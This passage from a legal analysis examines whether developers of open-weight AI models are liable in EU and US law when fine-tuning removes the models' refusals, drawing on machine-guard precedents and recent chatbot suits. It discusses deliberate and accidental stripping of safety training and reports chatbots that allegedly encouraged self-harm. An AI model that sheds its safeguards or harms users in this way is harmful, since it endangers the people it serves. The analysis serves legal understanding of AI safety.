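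Warnings matter more when no reasonable design measure would remove the danger and the developer is still allowed to market the model. In the airbag case, the German court held that a manufacturer must then warn about dangers from intended use and from obvious misuse, unless the product's users generally already know about them. If a product threatens people's health, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) has held that a manufacturer may even have to warn against use contrary to the product's purpose.

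Hacker and Holweg cite two German judgments on misuse, one from 1978 for the duty to guard against foreseeable misbehaviour by users and one from 1999 for the duty to warn. In the 1999 case, according to AXA's guide, a child of almost two put a hand into the feed slot of a paper shredder in a neighbour's flat and lost two fingers. The Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer should have warned about the danger, for example with a pictogram on the machine, because children and adults with thin fingers could reach the blades. The court did not accept that everyone knows not to reach into a shredder.

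In a 1998 fireworks case summarised by the legal publisher Haufe, the same court extended the duty to people further down the supply chain. The law did not forbid selling these fireworks to minors, but the packaging had to carry warnings that would deter shops from selling them to primary-school children who might use them unsupervised.

These judgments are most useful to the careless company's victim. Like the shop in the fireworks case, the fine-tuner stands between the maker and the person at risk and can act on a warning. A developer that knows fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals should tell fine-tuners so and advise them to repeat the safety tests before they supply the altered model. A vague statement that users are responsible for safety would probably not be enough. AXA reports that German courts require warnings to be prominent and to explain why the product is dangerous,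 and do not accept warnings buried in the instructions. The shredder case suggests that courts will not readily assume that professional fine-tuners already know about the effect, though a developer could argue that they do.

The cases are a poor match for deliberate removal because the company that acts deliberately and the hobbyist, unlike the child, understand the danger and want the altered model anyway. A warning would not have stopped them, and they might even have learned from it what to do. The German court requires warnings partly so that users can decide for themselves whether to accept a risk, but a bystander hurt by someone else's altered model does not get to make that decision.

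### The later-defect defence

For a developer without continuing control, the success of the later-defect defence in Article 11(1)(c) depends on how the court describes the defect.

If the defect is the absence of refusals, the developer has a good defence, because it can show that its original weights refuse the same request. Hacker and Holweg would generally hold only the fine-tuner liable if the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. In their example, a model gives harmful advice because of poor fine-tuning, and they conclude that the original developer did not market a defective product.

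If the defect is that the refusals were too easy to remove, the same test cannot detect it, because the original model would pass however fragile its refusals were. A more informative test would be to fine-tune the original weights on ordinary data and measure how many refusals remain. The weakness existed at release, so the later-defect defence fails. Hacker and Holweg accept elsewhere that a developer may be liable for failing to build in safeguards against foreseeable alteration and misuse, so their comparison of outputs cannot be a complete test of the developer's liability.

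The argument that the original model was defective is stronger when fine-tuning removes its safeguards by accident. If a car's brakes stopped working whenever the owner fitted ordinary new tyres, most people would blame the car's design, even though the brakes worked when it left the factory. Deliberately removing the safeguards is more like taking the brakes out. A court could still find the original design defective if the safeguards were unusually easy to remove and a version with more durable ones was ready, but it is more likely to see the danger as something the fine-tuner added.

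### The state-of-knowledge defence

Article 11(1)(e) exempts a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the manufacturer released the product or while it still controlled the product. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the manufacturer's actual knowledge. A small developer that had never read the research on fine-tuning would therefore be held to the same standard as a large laboratory that had carried out that research.

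The defence is unlikely to succeed against a claim that a model is defective because its refusals can be removed. In 2023, years before the earliest release that the directive can cover, researchers showed that fine-tuning removes them.

A developer might argue that it knew of the general problem but reasonably believed it had solved it, for example with tamper-resistant training that later failed. BMW was in a similar position in the airbag case. It had recalled an earlier model in 1999 because side airbags were going off by mistake, and had fitted the claimant's car with a newer system. According to the judgment DGUV published, a manufacturer that wrongly believes it has eliminated a known danger cannot rely on the defence. The defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, and BMW already knew about that risk.

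That reasoning could also defeat the defence when fine-tuning has a previously unknown effect. Suppose researchers discover in 2029 that fine-tuning certain 2027 models on a common type of business record makes them encourage self-harm. The developer would argue that nobody could have predicted this. A court that followed the airbag judgment might define the risk more broadly and reject the defence because it was well known in 2027 that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety behaviour in unexpected ways.

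The defence also does not cover every kind of defect. HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996) summarises a 1995 German ruling about bottled mineral water that limited the defence to design defects and excluded manufacturing defects. The airbag judgment later confirmed that the defence can also apply to missing warnings. A developer that accidentally published a corrupted copy of its weights could not rely on the defence in Germany, because the corruption would be a manufacturing defect.

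Article 18 lets countries restrict the defence further. They can keep existing exceptions to it, or introduce exceptions for specific categories of product if the new ones are proportionate and serve a public interest. A government could therefore remove the defence for AI models alone, after notifying the European Commission and giving it up to six months to issue an opinion.

A developer may know that others can remove its model's refusals but have no way to prevent it. The state-of-knowledge defence does not help the developer here, because it concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, not whether anyone could fix it. The lack of a fix matters earlier, when the court decides under Article 7 whether a safer design was available and whether the developer should have released the model without one.

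## US law on products altered after sale

A developer sued over an injury involving a model that someone else altered would probably argue that the alteration caused the injury. US state courts disagree about whether this alteration defence works when the manufacturer could foresee the change, as nearly every developer of an open-weight model can. The leading cases concern missing or damaged guards on factory, farm and kitchen machines.

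### Alteration in the two Restatements

The American Law Institute compiles its Restatements largely from court decisions and adds official comments. A Restatement has no legal force in a state until the state's courts or legislature adopt it, and they can adopt some sections without others. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, notes that Minnesota adopted section 402A of the Second Restatement in a 1967 court case. Minnesota law largely matches the later Third Restatement, but the state's Supreme Court has said that claimants need not prove a feasible alternative design to establish a basic case that a design was defective.

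Section 402A requires that a product reach the user "without substantial change." Read literally, this could end most claims against the developer of a fine-tuned model. But the Institute had too few decisions in 1965 to settle which changes should relieve a seller of liability, as Leibman explains in *Products Liability*, a 1983 survey of Indiana law. An official comment therefore left the question to the state courts and added that further processing would not always relieve the seller.

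Leibman finds two considerations in the comment's examples: whether the later change contributed to the injury, and whether responsibility passed to the person who made the change. The second depends partly on how certain the original seller could be about the product's final use. Developers know that people will fine-tune their models, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that they can rarely predict a particular one.

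Comment p to section 2 of the Third Restatement makes alteration part of the ordinary inquiry into a product's safety. The Restatement's basic rules do not require the product to be unchanged. In Compliance's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article for manufacturers, explains that misuse and alteration are relevant to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury and how to allocate fault. A manufacturer may have to design for foreseeable alterations and warn about them. The article lists disabling a machine's safety devices among the conduct that courts have found foreseeable. But juries have reached opposite conclusions about whether it is foreseeable that someone will rock a vending machine until it falls over.

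Foreseeability alone doesn't make a manufacturer liable. Fischer (1979), in *Role of Misuse in Products Liability Litigation*, points out that cars predictably go over cliffs, which is why road builders put up guardrails. But the carmaker isn't liable, because the danger is well known and nobody can build a useful car that survives the fall. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects people to remove its model's refusals is liable only if it should have designed the model differently, given a better warning or not released it.

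### A safety gate cut open

New York has the best-known rule in favour of manufacturers. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, stated it in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (Cooke, 1980). Gerald Robinson was working at Plastic Jewel when the moulds of a plastic-moulding machine closed on his hand. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a gate over the moulds, and the machine would run only while the gate was closed.

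Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which was impossible with the gate intact. It cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's Plexiglas window so a worker could reach the moulds while the machine was running. Reed-Prentice knew about this practice, as its representatives had seen the same hole in other machines at the factory before the sale. The company had refused in a letter to change its design.

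A jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe at the time of sale, and that this machine was safe until Plastic Jewel cut the gate. A manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The court recognised that workers' compensation law may prevent an injured employee from suing the employer, but it did not accept this as a reason to make the manufacturer pay.

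Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented, would have held Reed-Prentice liable for negligence. An expert had testified that the company could have made the $28,000 machine safe for this job with two-handed controls costing $200 or a redesigned gate costing $400 to $500. Fuchsberg compared the sale to giving a loaded gun to a boy who then fires it carelessly, because the manufacturer knew how its customer would misuse the machine.

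The majority's rule in *Robinson* would help a developer who predicts in the model card that users will train away the model's refusals. A claimant could use the prediction to prove that the developer foresaw the change, but foreseeing it is not enough for liability when someone deliberately disables a working safeguard.

### A guard made to come off

The same court recognised an exception six years later in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). A forklift driver was unloading a pallet when a roll of paper fell on his head. The forklift had originally had an overhead guard, but it was missing. The New York Court of Appeals allowed the claim to continue because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposefully made the forklift usable without the guard.

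Lower courts have disagreed about how broadly the exception applies. In *Rios v. Rockwell International Corp*, the guard on a press came off fairly easily for maintenance. The court held that removing such a guard was not a material alteration, and it left open whether a press that could run without its guard was reasonably safe. But in *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), New York's Appellate Division held that a grinder's removable guard did not automatically rule out the alteration defence.

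*Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case*, a note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports a similar result in the federal appeals court that covers New York. The worker lost because there was no evidence that the manufacturer meant anyone to use the grinder without its guard. In a decision published by the New York Courts, an appellate court described the exception slightly more broadly, applying it to products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature.

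### A shield that wore out

In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) considered a safeguard that had failed before anyone removed it. A grape farmer owned a tractor-driven post-hole digger with a plastic shield over a spinning joint. He drilled between 1,000 and 2,000 holes a year, and the shield sometimes hit the ground. It broke after two or three years. He reattached it several times, then took it off and did not buy a $40 replacement because he expected that one to break too.

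In 2004 the farmer lent the machine to a friend, who asked his 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, to hold it steady. The spinning joint caught her jacket, and the machine severed her right arm. The manual and labels on the machine warned against using it without the shield. A jury awarded her about $8.8 million, assigning 35% of the fault to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 30% to the farmer, and the rest to her stepfather and the dealer.

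The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Unlike Plastic Jewel, the farmer had not bypassed a working safeguard to suit his own needs. There was evidence that the shield had broken in foreseeable use, and a company engineer admitted that it had occasionally touched the ground in field tests. The company had never tested how much ground contact the shield could withstand. Owners must maintain their machines, but the court held that they need not keep replacing a defective safety part, even a cheap one.

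In dissent, Judge Smith argued that *Robinson* plainly covered the case, since an intact shield would have prevented the accident. He believed the jury had blamed the companies more than the farmer because the companies had more money. A wealthy developer might make the same complaint if a jury assigned it most of the fault for a small company's fine-tuning.

*Hoover* is the most useful of these New York cases for the careless company's victim. The company fine-tuned the model in an ordinary way, and the refusals weakened without anyone trying to remove them. A developer that knew this could happen but didn't test its model after ordinary fine-tuning would resemble the manufacturer that never tested how its shield held up to contact with the ground. The developer could still be liable even though the company could have repaired the refusals by adding safety examples to its training data.

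The developer would have a better defense if it had told fine-tuners to expect this. Abdus-Salaam noted that the case might have been different if the defendants had proved that the shield was reasonably designed but would need replacing. A developer could similarly argue that refusals need retraining after every fine-tuning run, as brake pads need replacing, but it would have to show that this was a reasonable design.

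### States where a foreseeable change does not end the claim

In New Jersey, a claimant can succeed even when someone has substantially altered the product. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, defines a substantial alteration as a later change that affects the product's safety as well as its design or function. The claimant must prove that no such alteration occurred, that a reasonably careful manufacturer could have anticipated the alteration, or that the original defect still helped cause the injury.

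This test is objective, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer itself foresaw the change. Jurors can consider what the industry knew or could have discovered with reasonable diligence. Published experiments on fine-tuning would therefore be strong evidence even against a developer that had never read them. Foreseeability only prevents the alteration from ending the claim, so the claimant must still prove that the design was defective.

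Indiana's courts also made foreseeability central. Leibman describes a worker named Craven, who sued the maker of a punch press for failing to warn him to use safety blocks. Others had changed the press after its sale. The appeals court held in 1981 that manufacturers must anticipate foreseeable changes, but Craven lost because he could not show that these changes were foreseeable and had not increased the danger. Indiana's current statute makes alteration a defence only if the seller could not reasonably have expected it.

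A claimant harmed by a fine-tuned model could have better evidence than Craven, because an expert can compare the altered model with an exact copy of the original. But the claimant would first need to obtain the altered weights or find out how the fine-tuner trained them.

*Jones v. Ryobi*, a 1994 federal appeals decision under Missouri law, is closer to *Robinson*. Someone had removed the guard from a printing press and disabled the switch that stopped the press from running without it. The court held that the seller was not liable for a third party's change that made a safe product unsafe, even if the change was foreseeable. A developer's liability for the same model release could therefore depend on which state's law applies.

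### Whether refusals resemble the gate or the guard

Deliberately removing a model's refusals is similar to cutting the hole in Plastic Jewel's gate. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and supplied no switch for turning the refusals off. The fine-tuner knew what the refusals were for and removed them. The original model would have refused the request that led to the injury, just as the intact gate would have protected Robinson's hand.

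A claimant would prefer to compare the model to the forklift in *Lopez*. The developer published the weights so that people could change them, the refusals are easy to remove, and the model remains useful without them. The press in *Rios* may be a better comparison, because its guard came off easily for a legitimate reason. If the developer also published the base model, which had no safety training, the claimant could argue that the developer itself supplied a version without the safeguard.

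The developer could reply that letting people change a model is different from intending them to use it without refusals. *Darsan* and the meat grinder case that Winston & Strawn reports both support this distinction. A licence that forbids removing safeguards would be useful evidence of the developer's purpose, while a tutorial on removing them would be evidence for the claimant, especially if a court applied the exception to products made to "encourage" use without a safety feature.

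In Compliance notes that a manufacturer can make alteration more likely by designing a product that is hard to use in its original form. For example, a safeguard that makes a model refuse legitimate questions about computer security gives security researchers an ordinary reason to retrain the model. In New Jersey, that reason would help a plaintiff show that the alteration was foreseeable. It would help much less in New York, where Robinson lost even though his employer could not do its work with the gate intact.

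Under New York law, deliberately removing a model's refusals is closer to altering the gate in *Robinson* than to the facts of *Lopez*, unless the developer encouraged people to use the model without refusals. If the *Lopez* exception covered every adaptable product, *Robinson* would protect very few manufacturers. Neither case fits the careless company, which wanted the refusals to keep working. Its model is more like the digger whose shield broke in use.

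### Showing a reasonable alternative design

If an alteration does not bar the claim, the claimant usually still needs to identify a safer design. Under the Third Restatement, the failure to use that design must have made the product "not reasonably safe". Even in Minnesota, where the rule on proof is more flexible, a jury would want to know what the developer should have done.

New Jersey gives manufacturers a complete defence if, when the product left their control, no practical and technically feasible alternative design could have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's intended function. The New Jersey Courts instruct jurors to weigh the safety benefits of any such design against its costs and disadvantages. A product can have several reasonably safe designs, and the manufacturer doesn't have to choose the best one.

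In *Hoover*, the claimant's expert proposed replacing the plastic shield with either a steel shield that would last as long as the digger or a built-in guard that would make the digger stop working if someone removed it. The equivalents for a model would be refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning and refusals that nobody can remove without making the model useless.

A claimant would struggle to prove that a developer could have built the second kind, since no published method has achieved this. The careless company's victim needs to show only that better refusals would have survived ordinary customer-service training. That should be easier to prove, but would still require tests on a comparable model and similar data.

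Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is easier to defend as a practical alternative, at least for some subjects, because it adds little to the cost of training. Low cost helps a claimant in a state that weighs the risks and benefits of a design. But Robinson's claim failed even though the $200 controls that Judge Fuchsberg mentioned would have cost about 0.7% of the moulding machine's price.

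The alternative design must also address the actual injury. Filtering out material on biological weapons would not have stopped a customer-service chatbot from recommending a dangerous mixture of cleaning products. A broader filter might have, but it could also have removed information that people need to avoid accidents. Under the notes to New Jersey's instructions, an alternative must improve overall safety, not just prevent one injury.

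If a claimant argued that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers, the developer could reply that this would impair the intended function of open weights. The claimant might then rely on New Jersey's broader risk-utility test, which allows jurors to consider whether a reasonably careful manufacturer would have sold the product at all, given its dangers and usefulness.

### What a warning could achieve

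A developer that defeats a design claim may still be liable for failing to warn. In 1993, a grinder caught the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant to the United States who had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week. Judge Calabresi recorded that he lost his right hand and lower forearm. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder with a guard, but someone removed it while the store owned the machine. The grinder carried no warning against use without the guard.

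In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about the removal of a safeguard even if *Robinson* bars the design claim. The court found that the reasons for not requiring manufacturers to design against later changes were weaker or absent for warnings. It left the federal court to decide whether Liriano had enough evidence.

In 1999, the Second Circuit upheld the jury's verdict for Liriano in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. It explained that a warning can tell people about a safer alternative as well as a danger. Drivers can see that a mountain road is steep, but they may need a sign to learn about an easier route. Likewise, meat workers may know that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that guards are available and that they can ask for one.

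This kind of warning could help the careless company. It may know that AI models make mistakes, but not that fine-tuning a model on its own harmless data can weaken the model's refusals, or that adding examples of proper refusals can limit this effect.

Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals already knows that the altered model will be less safe. The original developer could use the fine-tuner's stated aims, training data or advertising to show that a warning would have changed nothing.

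That evidence matters because the Second Circuit made it easier for Liriano to prove causation. Missing warnings about unguarded grinders tend to lead to this kind of injury, so the court presumed a causal link and required Hobart to produce evidence against it, which Hobart had not done. According to Leibman, Indiana courts similarly presume that people would follow an adequate warning, but manufacturers can rebut the presumption. A developer could rebut it fairly easily if the fine-tuner had advertised the model as having no safeguards.

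The injured person may never see the developer's warning, or even the model. Hobart could have put a label on the grinder where Liriano would see it. A developer can put a warning on the download page or in the model card, but the fine-tuner decides what later users see. The developer could train the model to display a warning, but further training could remove that behavior.

A bystander may still have a claim. In a case against the manufacturer Cincinnati, a decision published by the New York Courts described the duty to warn as extending to people exposed to a foreseeable and reasonable risk by a missing warning. A bystander hurt because of the careless company's chatbot could therefore argue that the company would have tested and repaired the chatbot if it had been warned. A bystander hurt by a deliberately altered model would have to identify someone a warning would have influenced,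 such as a later user who didn't know that the refusals were missing.

A plaintiff who wins a warning claim might still recover little from the developer. The jury in Liriano's case assigned 5% of the defendants' liability to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a later jury found Liriano one-third at fault. The jury in *Hoover* assigned much more of the fault to the manufacturer and distributor, but that claim concerned the machine's design.

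A developer may also have to warn users about a danger it learns of after release. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, which Steenson discusses, a seller must warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so. Minnesota recognises such a duty only in special cases. A developer usually can't contact everyone who downloaded its weights, but it could easily add a warning to the model's page. The warning would be more useful to people who had not yet fine-tuned the model than to those already using an altered copy.

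### Claims in the four cases

If a court treats the model as a product, which is also disputed, the careless company's victim has the best design claim against the developer. In New York, the victim would rely on *Hoover* and argue that the refusals were too fragile for normal fine-tuning. In New Jersey, the dispute would probably centre on whether a practical safer design existed, because the company's change was foreseeable. The victim could also bring a warning claim in either state. The company could not use its own fine-tuning as an alteration defence, because the chatbot was already defective when the company sold it.

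If a company deliberately removes a model's refusals, the developer would probably be protected from a design claim in New York under *Robinson*. The victim could try to invoke the *Lopez* exception, but would need evidence that the developer meant people to use the model without refusals. A New Jersey court could let the claim continue because the removal was foreseeable, but the victim would need to show a design that could have withstood a deliberate attack or made the resulting model less dangerous. The company that sold the altered model would be a more promising defendant in both states.

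The developer would have much the same defences against the hobbyist's victim. The hobbyist is not in the business of selling models, so section 402A does not apply to the free upload, and the victim would have to sue the hobbyist for negligence or another wrong. The victim might recover nothing from that suit, much as workers' compensation law may have prevented Robinson from suing his employer. In New York, the lack of another defendant would not make the developer liable. In New Jersey, a foreseeable act by the hobbyist or the stranger would not necessarily break the causal link, but the victim would still have to prove that the original model was defective.

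The private user is directly responsible for deliberately injuring someone, whether or not the developer is also liable. A warning claim against the developer would be very weak, because the user knew the refusals were gone and nobody else could have acted on a warning. In New Jersey, a design claim might be possible if the developer could have filtered out the specialised knowledge the user needed. In New York, the developer would argue that its original model refused the request and that the user deliberately disabled this safeguard.

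## Other questions a US claim must settle

The machine-guard cases all involved products that someone had sold. US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, and a developer that gives its weights away can also deny that it sold anything. When the harm results from a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal alone caused it.

### A mushroom guide and a chatbot

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. Two mushroom collectors had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988 to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court rejected their claims against the publisher. It feared that strict liability for words would discourage people from sharing ideas.

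The careless company's customer is in much the same position as the mushroom collectors, since both followed bad advice. But the Ninth Circuit accepted that some information can be a product. Courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products because they are technical tools, like compasses. The court added that software might also qualify if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". A chatbot that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests arguably fits that description if it answers one. The deliberate company's model does not, because it gives the answers the company wanted.

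The leading chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla. 2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character had urged him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, and the judge allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

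The court ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The ruling is also only partly useful against the developer of an open-weight model, because a weights file has no age check or reporting button that could be defective. The complaint about human mannerisms is the closest parallel, since it concerns how the characters behave. A claimant could argue that refusals are likewise part of the design. The parties would then dispute, as they would under the directive, whether the software or the information in its answer caused the harm.

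Character Technologies also argued that its app was a service. An open-weight developer would find that harder to argue, because it hands over a complete copy of the model and doesn't have to do anything more. Its better argument is that weights are intangible. The Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property", but it includes other things if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property. Downloading and keeping a file is arguably closer to buying goods than using a hosted chatbot is.

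### The chatbot cases in late 2026

No appeal court tested the product ruling in *Garcia*, because the case settled, as Futurism notes. The largest group of similar cases is in San Francisco, where an order of 3 February 2026 in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits against OpenAI from several California courts. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the twelve suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. In one of them, *Raine*, the claimants argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

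*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints, filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, which does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's safeguards are easy to circumvent. A claimant would make the same criticism of an open-weight model's refusals.

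OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google has argued in a California case that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable for product liability claims, as Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

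Courts also disagree about social media, the nearest comparison. As the Florida court noted in *Garcia*, a federal court in California decided in 2023 that some social media features could support product claims, while a California state court had called Facebook more like a service. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But the court in that case would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

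All these chatbot suits concern services that a company runs on its own computers. They may establish whether a model is a product, but they do not involve a developer's liability for changes that a stranger made to downloaded weights.

### Free speech and Section 230

Even if a model is a product, a developer may argue that the First Amendment bars the claim. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the amendment protects what chatbots write as speech. If so, most injury claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

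The judge in *Garcia* let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive. The judge drew on Justice Barrett's question in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether a person has made an expressive choice when an AI model selects what content to remove.

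On that approach, the deliberate company might have a better free-speech argument than the careless one if it had trained its model to promote a particular point of view. The careless company never chose to express the dangerous answer. A claimant suing the original developer would do better to challenge how the developer built the weights. A court in the social media litigation similarly distinguished harm caused by a platform's design features from harm caused by its content, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

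Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many chatbot disputes do not depend on the law. A developer might argue that a fine-tuned model's answers are the fine-tuner's content, but that argument would not address a claim about the developer's own design.

### Free downloads as commercial distribution

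Section 402A applies to a seller "engaged in the business of selling" the product, so a developer could argue that it sold nothing. Section 20 of the Third Restatement also covers businesses that supply products without selling them, including those that do so to promote other commercial activity. A company that gives away weights so that people will rent its cloud computers fits that description well.

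State courts do not have to follow the Restatement, and they have extended strict liability beyond sales. The court in *Garcia* noted that Florida's Supreme Court applied it to companies that lease products because the reasons for holding manufacturers and sellers liable applied to them too. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that profits indirectly from free downloads and can spread the cost of injuries over its paying customers. *Garcia* gives little guidance on free products because, although Character.AI was free to use, Sewell had paid $9.99 a month for the premium version.

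A university that publishes a research model and sells nothing related to it would have a good defence to strict liability. It could still be sued for negligence, which does not require a sale.

### The developer as a component supplier

Both companies in the four cases build the weights into a chatbot, so the developer could say that it supplied only a component. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, which the Florida court applied in *Garcia*, the supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

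- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Under the rule, suppliers do not have to investigate everything their customers make. A company that sells sound steel does not have to check the design of every ladder made from it. For an open-weight model, the first situation raises the earlier question of whether fragile refusals are a design defect. The second could make a developer liable even if its original weights were sound.

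In *Garcia*, the claim against Google survived under this rule. Two former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, and Garcia alleged that they had first built the underlying model at Google. She also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and supplied specialised processors without which the app could not have existed. The court held that these allegations, if proved, would amount to substantial participation. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Google did not create the app "or any component part of it".

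One passage of the order could help developers. The judge wrote that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. The order compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug maker chose to use the same label as the original manufacturer. A developer might argue that open weights are also just public technology, but a fine-tuner who downloads weights uses the developer's work itself rather than imitating it. The developer's own file, slightly altered, runs inside the chatbot, which makes it much more like a component than a published technique or a copied label.

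The developer has a stronger argument about participation. The order contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat maker, which had designed its seats together with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them. If that is not enough, publishing weights with a general tutorial should not be either. A developer would be much more exposed to liability if it sent engineers to help the careless company choose its training data, or fine-tuned the model for it as a paid service.

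The hobbyist and the private user change the model itself without building it into anything else, so claims in those cases depend on the rules for altered products, not the component rule.

### Negligence as an alternative

A negligence claim avoids several of these disputes because it concerns the developer's conduct. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. The social media verdict shows that a jury can find a technology company negligent even when the court will not apply product liability.

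The court in *Garcia* explained that a company owes a duty under Florida law when its activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm and the company is "in a position to control the risk". The judge found that releasing Character.AI to the public had created such a risk and that the defendants could control it.

The developer of an open-weight model would argue it has no control once people download the weights. A claimant could answer that the developer had complete control until then, since it chose the training data, decided how to test the model and could have kept the model on its own servers. The claimant's answer seems right for precautions before release, but a developer can hardly be negligent for failing to monitor copies it cannot see.

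*Winter* also shows that a negligence claim can fail when information causes the injury. The Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books, and it refused to require a warning. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas a developer trains its own model. A site that only hosts altered weights is closer to Putnam's position. The court accepted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily, and it distinguished a case in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine had examined a product and given it a seal of approval. A developer or hosting site that certified particular fine-tuned models as safe might take on a similar duty.

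To prove carelessness, a claimant could compare the developer's precautions with those that other developers took or that researchers recommended. One such precaution is to test a model before release by fine-tuning it for malicious use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer that skipped this test would have to explain why. If it ran the test, found a serious danger and released the model anyway, the results could be even more damaging in court.

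The victim could sue the hobbyist for negligence and point out that the hobbyist knowingly removed a safeguard and offered the resulting model to strangers. The careless company could be negligent for selling a fine-tuned chatbot without checking whether it still refused harmful requests.

A claimant might instead try the strict liability that applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* suggests that this liability could suit emerging technologies until people know what safety standards the technologies need. But a 1995 Illinois decision in the same casebook cites earlier rulings that making and selling handguns without defects is not such an activity, because the danger comes from how people use them. A developer could likewise argue that any danger from its weights comes from how people use them.

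### Crimes by the fine-tuner or user

In the fourth case, the private user removes the model's refusals and then deliberately hurts someone. The developer would argue that this crime is a superseding cause, a later event so independent of the developer's conduct that the law no longer treats that conduct as a cause of the injury.

Someone else's deliberate crime often relieves a defendant of liability, but not if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent, under section 449 of the Second Restatement. If a landlord carelessly leaves the front door of a block of flats without a working lock, and an intruder attacks a tenant, the landlord is not relieved of liability by the crime, because the purpose of a lock is to keep intruders out.

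A claimant could compare a model's refusals to the lock, since both exist partly to stop criminals. If publishing a model whose refusals anyone could remove was careless, it was careless because a person like the private user might remove them and hurt someone. The crime would then be part of the risk the developer created.

But the exception applies only if the developer was careless in the first place, and the developer would argue that it acted reasonably. Jess Miers, a lawyer who specialises in internet law, told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately circumvents its reasonable safeguards. The landlord's door also had no working lock, whereas the model's refusals worked until the private user removed them.

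*Port Authority v. Arcadian*, a federal appeals decision from 1999, shows how a court might respond. Terrorists used fertiliser to make the bomb they set off at the World Trade Center in 1993. The buildings' owner sued the fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have made their products harder to detonate. The court rejected the claim, partly because the attack was not foreseeable enough to create a duty and partly because the bombers had turned a safe product into a dangerous one.

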